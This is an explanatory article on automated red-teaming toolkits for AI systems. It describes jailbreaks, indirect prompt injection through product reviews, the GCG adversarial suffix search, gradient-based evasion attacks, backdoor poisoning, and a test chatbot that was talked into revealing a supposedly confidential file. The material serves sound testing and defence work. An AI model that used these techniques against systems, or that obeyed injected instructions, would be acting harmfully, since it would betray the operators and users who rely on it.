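# Automated red-teaming toolkits for language models: Promptfoo, LangTest, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and similar tools

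## What the tools test and the parts they share

Automated red-teaming toolkits are programs that send large numbers of hostile or altered inputs to an AI system and then score its outputs. Most are open source. The system under test, called the target, may be a language model, an application built on one, or a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Well-known toolkits include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, LangTest, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo. Their methods of getting inputs range from calculus to collections of known tricks, but they share most of their components.

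A red team attacks its own side's systems to expose their weaknesses, and the term comes from warfare by way of cybersecurity (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024). For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities. The definition covers both unforeseen behaviour and deliberate misuse.

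### Why people automated it

A language model accepts any text, so testers can't try every possible input. Derczynski and colleagues describe the potential adversary as anyone with internet access and a decent command of language. A model's answers also vary between runs because it usually picks its words partly at random. An attack that fails several times may work on the next try, so one good answer proves little. Vendors also update models that are already in use, so old test results become outdated.

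For years people wrote the test inputs by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write them instead. They had it continue a list of questions to ask someone, collected half a million different questions, and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The hand-written set they used for comparison had 2,598 opening questions.

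Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that this volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT. The team still wants people to choose the risks and judge the difficult answers, and warns against using the tool to take humans out of the work.

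### One test from start to finish

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four tools, including garak and PyRIT, and found that they share a design. Each tool has pairs of components, one that produces attacks and one that decides whether they worked, and the results go into a report. The full process has five steps: describe the target, produce inputs, send them, grade the answers, and report the results. For example, a shop could use these steps to test whether its customer-service chatbot wrongly promises refunds, which only staff may approve.

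The tester first tells the tool how to reach the chatbot and what the chatbot is for. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* page calls the description of what the chatbot is for the "purpose". For the shop, it might state that the users are customers, that the chatbot may explain the returns policy and look up a customer's own order, and that it may not approve payments. The purpose is optional, but according to Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide, it significantly improves both the test inputs and the grading.

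Next the tool produces inputs for an attack goal, the single unwanted behaviour that a test tries to cause. Here the goal is a promise of a refund. Promptfoo's *Contracts Plugin* is a ready-made module for this kind of goal, and its sample input for a customer-service bot is a request for the bot to agree to a refund. A tool can generate many variants, such as a request from a customer in a hurry or from one who claims that an employee has already agreed. It can also change how the request is delivered, for example by encoding it or spreading it over several messages.

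The tool sends each input to the chatbot through a programming interface, or through an automated browser that operates the shop's web page, and stores the reply. One input sent in pursuit of a goal, or one whole conversation, counts as one attempt.

Grading is harder. The contracts module has the grader look for explicit agreement, definite financial commitments, claims to an authority the chatbot lacks, and "if-then" statements that create an obligation. A reply is acceptable if it explains the policy and refers the customer to the staff, but fails if it says the money is on its way. A reply that the shop will refund the lamp in full if it arrived broken is harder to classify. It is an explanation of the policy if the shop's published policy says exactly that, and a new promise otherwise. The grader can distinguish these cases only if somebody wrote the policy into the description at the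 start.

"Grader" here means whatever makes this decision, and there are four main kinds:

- A string match searches the reply for fixed words. It is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but a search for "promise you a refund" also catches "I can't promise you a refund". That is a false alarm, an acceptable answer that the grader counts as a successful attack.
- A classifier learns one category, such as offensive text, from labelled examples. Perez and colleagues used one of these.
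- A language model reads the reply together with written criteria and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It suits rules like the shop's, for which nobody has trained a classifier.
- A person is slow and expensive. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless turned to subject experts for content that neither they nor a language model could assess.

All of these graders make mistakes, and when there are few tests, a single mistake noticeably changes the pass rate. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a worked example from a security firm, manual review found one attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate from 93.33% to 86.66%.

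The last step is to write a report. garak, for example, logs every input and output, logs the apparently successful attacks separately, and produces a summary page. For the shop, the useful part is the exact conversation in which the chatbot failed, because someone has to read it and decide what to change.

### Three kinds of target

The refund test makes sense only because the shop has a refund rule. Both the definition of failure and the evidence a grader needs depend on the kind of target.

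A classifier with fixed labels is the simplest case. Suppose the shop also runs a program that sorts incoming messages into "refund request", "complaint" and "other". A perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a typing error, that should not change the right answer. If the typing error moves a message from "refund request" to "other", the classifier has failed. NIST uses the term adversarial example for an input that somebody modified to cause such a mistake, and notes that researchers demonstrated them against spam filters as early as 2004. Grading only requires comparing the program's label with the right one, without judging tone or intent. It is harder to make sure that the change did not alter the message's meaning.

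A bare language model fails a test when it produces output that somebody has ruled out, such as abusive text, code for malware, private passages from the training data, or a recommendation of a software package that doesn't exist. There is no list of right answers to check its output against. Derczynski and colleagues stress that a failure in one context may be no problem in another, and that something counts as an attack only if there is a policy for it to violate. For example, a bare model that writes "we will refund you" hasn't broken a rule, because it doesn't represent a shop.

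An application puts the model among other parts: standing instructions from the operator, filters on input and output, documents, and tools, meaning functions that the model can call to send an email or fetch a file. Failure now includes actions. In the NVISO example, the consultant Tanguy Snoeck built a deliberately weak chatbot that could report the weather, retrieve company documents and send mail. An ordinary user had permission only for the weather. No code enforced this; the application just told the model what the user's permissions were and relied on it to comply. In one failed test a plausible story about a new job in procurement was enough, and the chatbot returned what it presented as the contents of a confidential price file. (The tools returned invented data, so nothing real leaked.)

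Results for one kind of target often don't apply to another. A filter may stop an answer that the bare model would have given, and a document store gives attackers a route that the bare model doesn't have. Some faults don't involve the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video application in which an outdated media component let an attacker reach internal resources with a crafted file. Testing the model with hostile prompts would not have found this fault.

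### What the attacker sees and does

White-box access means that the tester can see the model's internals, especially its parameters, and calculate which change to an input would push the output furthest in the wrong direction. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. NIST also recognises gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. White-box tests assume a very well-informed attacker because they are meant to show the worst case. Black-box tests are closer to the position of a customer using the shop's chat window. Most commercial systems don't offer full access, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple hand-written techniques often work as well as calculated ones, and sometimes better.

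Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target's answers. A static attack uses an input that is fixed in advance or produced by a fixed rule, whatever the target answers. An adaptive attack changes its next attempt based on earlier answers. Promptfoo's *Architecture* page describes an adaptive loop in which the tool sends an attack, grades the reply and, if the attack failed, writes a follow-up with the earlier attempts as context. The loop ends when an attack works or the attempts run out. A language model called the attacker model usually writes the hostile inputs. An attack that uses an attacker model can still be static. For example, the model that wrote the half-million questions in 2022 did not receive the chatbot's replies to them.

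Jailbreaks and prompt injections are often confused. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user. Prompt injection places instructions in text that an application reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a web page, and the user may then be the victim. If the shop's chatbot reads product reviews, an attacker could hide an instruction about refunds in a review and wait for another customer to ask about the product. NIST attributes many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing firmly marks the review as data. The two attacks can overlap, since injected text can contain a jailbreak.

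A threat model combines these choices by specifying who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and how many attempts they have. For the shop, the attacker could be a customer who wants money back and has black-box access and ten attempts, or a stranger who can post reviews. The person in the threat model needn't be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues also play ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, and they think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't looking for it.

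### Counting successes

The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or attempts that the grader counts as successful. The rate can differ depending on whether it is calculated by goal or by attempt. Suppose the shop's tester sets 20 goals, such as getting the model to promise a refund, reveal another customer's address or invent a discount, and makes ten attempts at each, for a total of 200. If the grader counts 12 successes, the ASR by attempt is 12/200, or 6%.

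Suppose those 12 successes fall on five of the 20 goals. The ASR by goal is then 5/20, or 25%. It would be 10% if they fell on two goals, and 60% if each fell on a different goal. The ASR by attempt would be 6% in every case.

Both ways of counting are valid. Counting by attempt gives the chance that a single try works, and counting by goal gives the share of forbidden goals an attacker can achieve with ten tries at each. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider the name "attack success rate" misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when published rates are shares of goals. They also found that studies often leave the definition ambiguous. If a tool stops at the first success, the rate by attempt is harder to interpret, because easy goals contribute few attempts to the total. The rate by goal tends to rise with the number of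 attempts allowed for each goal.

### Finding faults and measuring safety

If the shop wants to repair its chatbot, it can start from a single conversation in which the chatbot improperly promises a refund. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to success rates mostly don't apply to it, because the input can be unrepresentative as long as the fault is real. Microsoft worked this way on its Phi-3 language models, with repeated rounds of attack and repair.

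The same scan must meet much stricter requirements if it is used to measure how safe the chatbot is. The goals have to represent what attackers will want, the attempts have to resemble theirs, and the grader has to be right nearly always. In the 2022 experiment, Perez and colleagues trained their question-writer to provoke offensive replies, and the success rate per attempt rose from 3.7% to over 40%, although the chatbot was the same. The question-writer had found one theme that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Neither percentage is much use as a measure of the chatbot's safety without a description of the questions.

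A scan that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far such a clean result should shift a belief. If harmful-answer rates of one prompt in 100 and one in 200 seem equally likely beforehand, 520 independent prompts with no harmful answer lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, which is good evidence against it. But if the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)<sup>520</sup>, or about 0.77, and the same result only lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. To judge whether the system can produce the harmful answer at all, Kaur gives the weight to a single reproduced failure, since a clean result provides almost no evidence about this at any feasible number of prompts.

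## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: computed attacks on classifiers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against those attacks. It mainly covers classifiers, and most of its attacks calculate a small change to an input instead of trying hostile phrases.

IBM created ART and made it open source in 2018. In June 2020 the project moved to the LF AI & Data Foundation, the branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts AI projects, and reached the foundation's "graduate" level in December 2021. Microsoft's Counterfit, a toolkit for security testers, builds on ART. The US defence research agency DARPA funded part of the work on ART, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, the library's page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages.

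Development has slowed. The download counter pepy.tech (*adversarial-robustness-toolbox*) lists 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025, as the latest release and shows about 27,700 downloads in 30 days. The tracker beam (*Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?*, 2026) dates the last code change to November 13, 2025 and labels the project "dying". OpenTrain puts the last update about a month later. The Linux Foundation's own dashboard, LFX Insights (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*), labels the project "active", with three maintainers and a median response time of 30 days. Although the labels conflict, the figures suggest that a few people still maintain the library but rarely publish anything new.

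This matters little for the attacks, which are mostly published mathematics, but it matters more for security. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in all versions of the toolbox up to 1.20.1. The component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, loads model files unsafely, so a doctored file can run its own code on the tester's machine.

### One interface for many models

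Code written for a model in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, won't normally run on a model from another framework. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes how ART uses a wrapper, a thin layer of code around the model, to give every model the same few commands. One command returns the model's predictions, and another returns the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Each attack uses only these commands, so it runs unchanged on any wrapped model that supports them.

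Not every model supports every attack. Some attacks need a gradient, which a neural network usually has. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so the tester has to use attacks that need only predictions. ART can also wrap an ordinary Python function, such as one that just sends a photograph to a remote service and returns the label.

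The shared interface also helps with comparisons, since users can run exactly the same attack code against two models. Nicolae and colleagues ask users to publish the library version with their results, because a new version may change those results.

### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* divides the threats into four families.

Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model. IBM's *什么是对抗性机器学习？* ("What is adversarial machine learning?") describes the best-known case, in which Google researchers added faint visual noise to a photograph of a panda. The model then labelled it a gibbon, with more confidence than it had given to "panda".

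Poisoning changes the training data. Nicolae and colleagues describe a street-sign classifier that performed well on ordinary images but mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed limit signs, because somebody had added examples with the sticker to the training set. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor. It is easier to use than an evasion attack because the attacker needs only the sticker, not a calculated pattern of noise.

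An extraction attack copies a model by querying it and imitating its answers. IBM cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent $50 on queries to a language model and built a clone that imitated its reading comprehension with 87% accuracy.

Inference attacks reveal information about a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If a model was trained on a psychiatric hospital's files, someone who has part of a person's medical record could run it through the model and judge from the prediction's confidence whether that person had been a patient.

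By 2022 ART had more poisoning attacks and defences than any other library, according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022). But evasion attacks are the most similar to red-teaming a language model, because in both cases the attacker controls only the input.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the shop with the refund chatbot also has a program that classifies photographs of returned goods as "damaged" or "undamaged", and pays a refund for goods classified as damaged. A dishonest customer has an intact lamp and wants the program to classify its photograph as "damaged".

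Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It adjusts an input to raise the model's loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the model does on input x if y is the right label. A common choice of loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while FGSM keeps them fixed.

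The gradient g of the loss has one entry for each feature of the input, for example each pixel. The entry is positive if raising that feature raises the loss, and negative if it lowers it. For a small change δ, the new loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker may change each feature by at most ε (epsilon) in either direction. Each term in the sum involves only one feature, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The attack is therefore

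x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The perturbation depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. The estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values.

A linear classifier with three features is small enough to work by hand. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and it answers "undamaged" if the score is above zero. The photograph of the lamp has features (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), so the score is

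2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3,

and the label is "undamaged". The loss for that label rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are the opposite of the signs of the weights: (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1 the new input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the score becomes

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05.

The label flips to "damaged".

There are eight ways to raise or lower each of the three features by 0.1, and only this one flips the label, so random noise of the same size would succeed one time in eight. The advantage of calculated changes over random ones grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 features whose weights are all 1 or −1, random changes of 0.1 mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 3, while calculated changes all push it the same way and move it by 100. This is a large part of why an attack can change the label of a photograph with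 many thousands of pixels without making it look any different.

ART's version also limits each value to the valid range, so a pixel can't go darker than black. Its targeted form lowers the loss for a label the attacker chooses instead of raising the loss for the current one. ART can also search for the smallest ε that works by trying larger and larger values. In the example, a search in steps of 0.02 would fail at 0.08 and succeed at 0.10, although the true threshold is 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. Smaller steps would locate the threshold more precisely.

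### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step of size ε. That is enough for a linear model, whose gradient signs are the same everywhere. In a neural network the signs change along the way, so a single step can miss an adversarial example. Suppose the label changes only if one feature rises by between 0.03 and 0.06. FGSM with ε = 0.1 overshoots that range, but an attack that takes steps of 0.02 reaches it on the second step.

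Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps. It moves each feature by a small amount α (alpha) in the direction of the gradient's sign, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and moves again:

xₜ₊₁ = project(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)).

The projection keeps the total change within the limit. If each feature may change by at most ε, the projection reduces any larger change to ε. With α = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the scores for the lamp are 0.16 after one step and 0.02 after two. The third step would bring the total change in each feature to 0.12. The projection reduces this to 0.1, and the score is again −0.05.

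According to IBM, PGD requires dozens or hundreds of gradient calculations, compared with one for FGSM. PGD is a much stronger attack, and IBM notes that models hardened only against FGSM remain vulnerable to stronger methods.

### An attack that sees only the label

The dishonest customer probably can't compute the gradient of the shop's model, but they can upload photographs and see whether a refund arrives. ART includes several attacks that work with this limited access. HopSkipJump is among the least demanding because it needs only the predicted label, not probabilities.

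It begins with an input that already has the wanted label, such as a photograph of a broken lamp, and moves it towards the original. In the three-feature example, it could start from (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), which scores −0.35 and is labelled "damaged". The point halfway to the original, (0.2, 0.5, 0.15), is also labelled "damaged". The point halfway from there to the original, (0.25, 0.45, 0.175), is labelled "undamaged". The boundary between the two labels lies between these last two points, and the attacker can locate it as precisely as they like by continuing to halve the gap.

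The customer now has a photograph that only just counts as "damaged", but it may still look wrong. The attack sends many slightly different versions of it and records the label of each. On average, the changes that gave "damaged" point to one side of the boundary and those that gave "undamaged" point to the other. The attack estimates the gradient's direction from the difference between the two averages, without seeing the gradient itself. It takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats. Each round should bring the altered photograph closer to the original.

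This takes many queries, often thousands, and a shop might notice the repeated uploads of the same lamp. To avoid notice, an attacker can instead use a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker can inspect, in attacks that Nicolae and colleagues describe. The attacker computes the change on the surrogate and then tries it on the real target. Such changes often transfer between image classifiers.

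### Scoring without a judge

The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack alters them. Suppose the shop's model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 labelled photographs, but only 380 after a PGD attack with ε = 0.03 (pixels scaled from 0 to 1). Its accuracy under attack is 38%. The attack success rate is 60%, because the attack caused errors on 570 of the 950 photographs the model had classified correctly.

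Readers need ε, the name of the attack, its settings and the pixel scale to interpret either percentage. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but is invisible if they run from 0 to 255.

The other common measure is the size of the smallest change that works. ART's version, which Nicolae and colleagues call empirical robustness, divides the size of each successful change by the size of the input and takes the average. For the lamp, with size measured as Euclidean length, this is √0.03/√0.29, or about 0.32. The average leaves out every input on which the attack failed, so it can be badly misleading. Suppose an attack beats one classifier on all 100 test inputs with a relative change of 0.10, and beats a second classifier on only one of the 100 with a change of 0.05. The second classifier gets the worse score, although it withstood 99 of the 100 attacks. The figure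 should therefore always appear next to the success rate.

As with the shop's message sorter, grading only means comparing two labels. Choosing ε takes judgement, because the test is valid only if changes within that limit leave the right answer unchanged. If ε is so large that the lamp in the photograph really does look cracked, "damaged" is not a mistake. A small ε also excludes some changes that a person would consider harmless. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by a lot, and ART has a separate attack for rotations and shifts.

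### Surviving the supplied attacks

High accuracy under attack shows only that a model withstood the attacks that were run, at the settings used, and the model may still fail against an attack designed for its particular defence. This is the main objection to testing with a fixed library, and experience strongly supports it.

Feature squeezing, one of the defences in ART, shows how the problem arises. It rounds each feature down to one of a few levels before passing it to the model. With eight levels, the lamp's features (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) become (2/7, 2/7, 1/7), and the score is about 0.36. A tiny change to the input usually changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An FGSM attack that uses this gradient leaves the input unchanged, and the accuracy under attack looks excellent.

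An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, which gives the same altered input as before, (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The defence rounds this to (1/7, 3/7, 0), the score is −1/7, and the label flips. The defence had disabled the attacker's search method without removing the weakness.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven depended on effects of this kind. They broke six of them completely and one partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to attack their own defences first. ("Adaptive" in that title means tailored to a defence. In the sense of responding to the target's earlier answers, HopSkipJump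 is adaptive and FGSM isn't.)

ART has partial remedies. If the tester registers a preprocessing defence with the wrapper, the library computes the gradient through the defence, or approximates it where no gradient exists. Against a defence that changes inputs at random, it can average the gradient over many random versions. Attacks such as HopSkipJump use no gradients, and if one of them does better than PGD, the gradients were probably misleading. Testers can also raise ε until the attacker can turn any image into plain grey, and if the accuracy is still well above chance, something is wrong with the test.

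After that, someone has to study the defence and write an attack for it. ART makes this easier because a new attack can use the same commands as the others, but a person still has to devise it. The alternative is a proof, which the library supports through randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that no change of a certain kind and below a certain size will alter the label. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided their changes stay within those limits.

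### From pixels to words

FGSM requires inputs that can change by small amounts, which text can't do. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't add 0.1 to the token "refund".

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But after a step of size ε, the embedding lies between tokens and corresponds to no text. The nearest real token is usually the one the attacker started with. Text also has no equivalent of a safe ε, because adding the word "not" to "I want a refund" reverses the message, while replacing half of the words with synonyms may leave it intact.

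Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) avoids the first of these problems. Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It is a jailbreak that adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker searches for a suffix that minimises a loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with words of agreement. The loss targets these opening words because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

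With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token, too many to try at every step. The attack therefore uses the gradient to estimate roughly how each replacement would change the loss. It keeps the most promising tokens for each position, say 256, which leaves 5,120 replacements. It picks a few hundred of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Then it starts again from the new suffix.

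The attack has to run the model because the estimates are poor. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. For example, the gradient might predict a fall in the loss of 0.7 for token A and 0.6 for token B. When the attack tries both, A may raise the loss by 0.1 and B may lower it by 0.3, so the attack keeps B. In the attack's name, "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" refers to always taking the best candidate found.

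GCG needs white-box access to at least one model, though not necessarily to the target. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on several open models at once and found that it often worked on closed models too. The suffixes tend to look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch many of them. Promptfoo gives GCG a low rating among its attack methods.

GCG attacks are also harder to score than attacks on classifiers. A low loss means that the reply probably starts with agreement, but the model may still go on to refuse or produce something useless, so a person or a program has to read the reply.

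### What ART offers for text

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offers very little for text. Its documentation mentions images, tables, audio and video as data types. It lists more than 50 evasion attacks, counting versions for different frameworks, but none is named as an attack on text or on a language model, and GCG is not included. Three entries contain "ASR", which here stands for automatic speech recognition. These attacks alter sound recordings so that a program transcribes them wrongly. The notes for the last major update, in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, list support for newer object-detection models and a new robustness score, but nothing for language models.

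The original paper does include a text example, on detecting poisoned data. Nicolae and colleagues took a network trained on film reviews, some of them poisoned, and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for each review. Within the poisoned class, the recordings fell into two clusters, one for the legitimate reviews and one for the planted ones. The method works for text because it examines the network's internal activity and doesn't have to change any words.

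With extra work, a tester can also wrap a text classifier in ART. If the shop's message sorter first turns each message into word counts, ART can attack the counts. The attack may produce counts that no real message could have, such as 1.3 occurrences of "refund", so the tester then has to find a real sentence that has similar counts and keeps the original meaning.

The library suits the photograph sorter, or a fraud detector that works on tables of numbers, where a tester can change an input slightly and knows the right label. It is the wrong tool for the shop's chatbot because it has no attacker model to write requests, cannot carry on a conversation, and has no grader that could recognise a promise of a refund.

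## LangTest: altered inputs and minimum pass rates

LangTest is a Python library that alters test inputs by fixed rules, such as swapping letters, changing capitals or replacing names, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. It works on text and needs only black-box access because, unlike the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, it doesn't calculate changes for the particular model.

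John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, created LangTest. KDnuggets' *Introducing the Testing Library for Natural Language Processing* (2023) presented the library under its original name, nlptest or NLP Test. Nazir, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2024) described it under its new name in *LangTest*, published in the journal *Software Impacts*. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms now lists the code under Pacific AI. Talby, one of the library's authors, gave the talk *Securing Clinical Trust* (2025) under that company's name.

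Pacific AI's *LangTest* page lists 2.8.0 as the latest release. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of langtest* dates version 2.6.0 to more than a year ago, so the library still gets updates, though not often.

### Generate, run and report

A user starts by naming a task, a model and a set of texts. One common task is named entity recognition, in which the model marks the names of people, places and organisations. The user then uses three commands. "Generate" produces a table of altered inputs, each with an expected result. "Run" sends the inputs to the model and marks each one as a pass or a failure. "Report" calculates the pass rate for each type of test and compares it with a minimum the user has set.

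The user can edit the table between the first two steps, even in a spreadsheet. John Snow Labs' *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library* estimates that 80% of the work is automated and recommends manual checks for the rest. The user can also save the tests and rerun them on the next version of the model, as programmers do with ordinary software tests.

LangTest has more than 60 types of test. Most belong to five families, and only robustness and bias tests alter the input.

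- Robustness tests imitate errors and variations in writing. "I live in Berlin" becomes "I liive in Berlin", and the model should still mark Berlin as a location. Other tests remove punctuation, add slang, or insert the mistakes typical of dyslexic writers, scanned documents and dictation.
- Bias tests change who the text is about. "John Smith is responsible" becomes "Wang Li is responsible", and a model that judges sentiment should give both the same label. Other tests change the gender, religion or country.
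- Fairness tests leave the text alone and compare the model's accuracy for different groups, using the F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: how many of the model's labels are right, and how many of the true cases it finds.
- Representation tests examine the data. One requires at least 30 examples each for male, female and unknown gender.
- Accuracy tests set a minimum for the model's overall score.

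LangTest's fairness test only requires a model to reach a minimum score for each gender. In John Snow Labs' example the minimum F1 is 0.85, so a model that scores 0.86 for women and 0.99 for men passes. The company acknowledges that the test doesn't require nearly equal accuracy and that it leaves out non-binary people.

### The model's first answer as the standard

Tests that alter an input usually compare the model's answer with its answer to the original. John Snow Labs' *LangTest* documentation defines the "expected result" as the model's prediction on the unaltered text, and the test passes if the prediction on the altered text matches it. This requires no labeling, so the shop could take last month's messages, add typing errors, and count how often its message sorter gives a different answer. Only certain tests, such as those for F1, need correct labels.

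The drawback is that the pass rate measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose the sorter labels 80 of 100 messages correctly, and the tester then adds a typing error to each one:

| Label before | Label after | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72 | pass |
| right | wrong | 8 | failure |
| wrong | same wrong label | 12 | pass |
| wrong | right | 5 | failure |
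| wrong | different wrong label | 3 | failure |

The pass rate is 84%, while accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 77%. In twelve of the passes the model repeats a wrong answer, and in five of the failures it corrects one.

The rule also fails when the alteration changes the correct answer. John Snow Labs gives the example of a fake news detector tested on "Paris is the Capital of France". A bias test that substitutes a poorer country changes this to "Paris is the Capital of Sudan". A good detector should classify the two sentences differently, but LangTest would count that as a failure unless someone had removed the row.

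A language model's answers vary between runs, so some mismatches would occur even if the tester didn't alter the text. The tester could estimate how many by sending a sample of unaltered inputs twice.

The developers' documents don't always follow the rule. Their sample table for bias lists four altered versions of "John Smith is responsible", with the expected results positive, negative, neutral and negative. All four come from the same original, so they should have the same expected result. The table is probably just an illustration.

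### A comparison of eleven models

In *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), Cecchini, Chakravarthy and colleagues, all at John Snow Labs, used LangTest to rank language models. They tested eleven models on 16 sets of questions, with ten kinds of alteration, including changed capitalization, typing errors, slang and synonyms. The robustness score was the share of answers that stayed the same.

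GPT-4 had the highest average robustness score, 0.91, and the small model phi-2 had the lowest, 0.77. Five models tied at 0.88, including flan-t5-xxl, which had the lowest average accuracy, 0.22. On a set of medical multiple-choice questions, its answers stayed the same 92% of the time when the questions were altered, but were correct 15% of the time. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of its answers may have been in a form that the grader couldn't match. Cecchini and colleagues conclude that a model can be robust but inaccurate, or accurate but not robust.

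The ranking is outdated because all eleven models are several generations old, but it still shows why a robustness score should be read alongside an accuracy score.

### Scoring free text

Two labels are easy to compare, but two free-text answers may mean the same thing in different words, so LangTest needs a rule for how much difference to allow. John Snow Labs' *Testing the Question Answering Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes three methods.

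String distance compares the characters in two answers. One version, the Jaro distance, runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings with nothing in common. It equals 1 minus the average of three fractions. The first two are the shares of each string's characters that have a match nearby in the other, and the third is the share of matches that are in the same order. For "You can get a refund" and "You can't get a refund", the fractions are 20/20, 20/22 and 18/20, so the distance is about 0.06. The developers' example uses a threshold of 0.1, so these two answers would count as the same. "Yes" and "Yes, it is" are 0.23 apart and would count as different.

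Embedding distance roughly compares the meaning of two answers. A separate model computes one embedding for each whole answer, and LangTest measures how close the two embeddings are. This method is better at matching "Yes" with "Yes, it is", but it can still rate sentences that differ only by a "not" as similar. The developers' example sets a "cosine distance threshold of 0.9". This is presumably a minimum similarity, because almost any two answers would pass if it were the maximum distance. Users should check this before relying on the scores.

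By default, a language model reads the question and both answers and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It can recognise the "not", but it also makes mistakes. For this method, the developers call the expected answer "ground truth", which normally means the correct answer rather than the model's first one. A tester should check which of the two the table contains.

### The developers' sample report

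John Snow Labs published a sample report for a model that recognises named entities. The pass rates below follow from its counts.

| Test | Passes | Failures | Pass rate | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove punctuation | 252 | 45 | 85% | 75% | pass |
| Replace with Asian names | 169 | 110 | 61% | 80% | fail |
| Minimum examples per gender | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Minimum F1 per gender | 2 | 1 | 67% | 100% | fail |
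| Minimum overall F1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | pass |

The first line covers 297 sentences. If they are a random sample of the sentences the model will meet, the 95% interval for the true pass rate is roughly 81% to 89%. The whole interval is above the 75% minimum, so the pass is fairly reliable. An observed rate of 76% would also have passed, but its interval would be about 71% to 81%, so the true rate could easily have been below the minimum. With this many sentences, the observed rate must be at least about 80% for the whole interval to be above 75%. LangTest compares only the observed rate with the minimum, so the tester has to calculate the interval separately.

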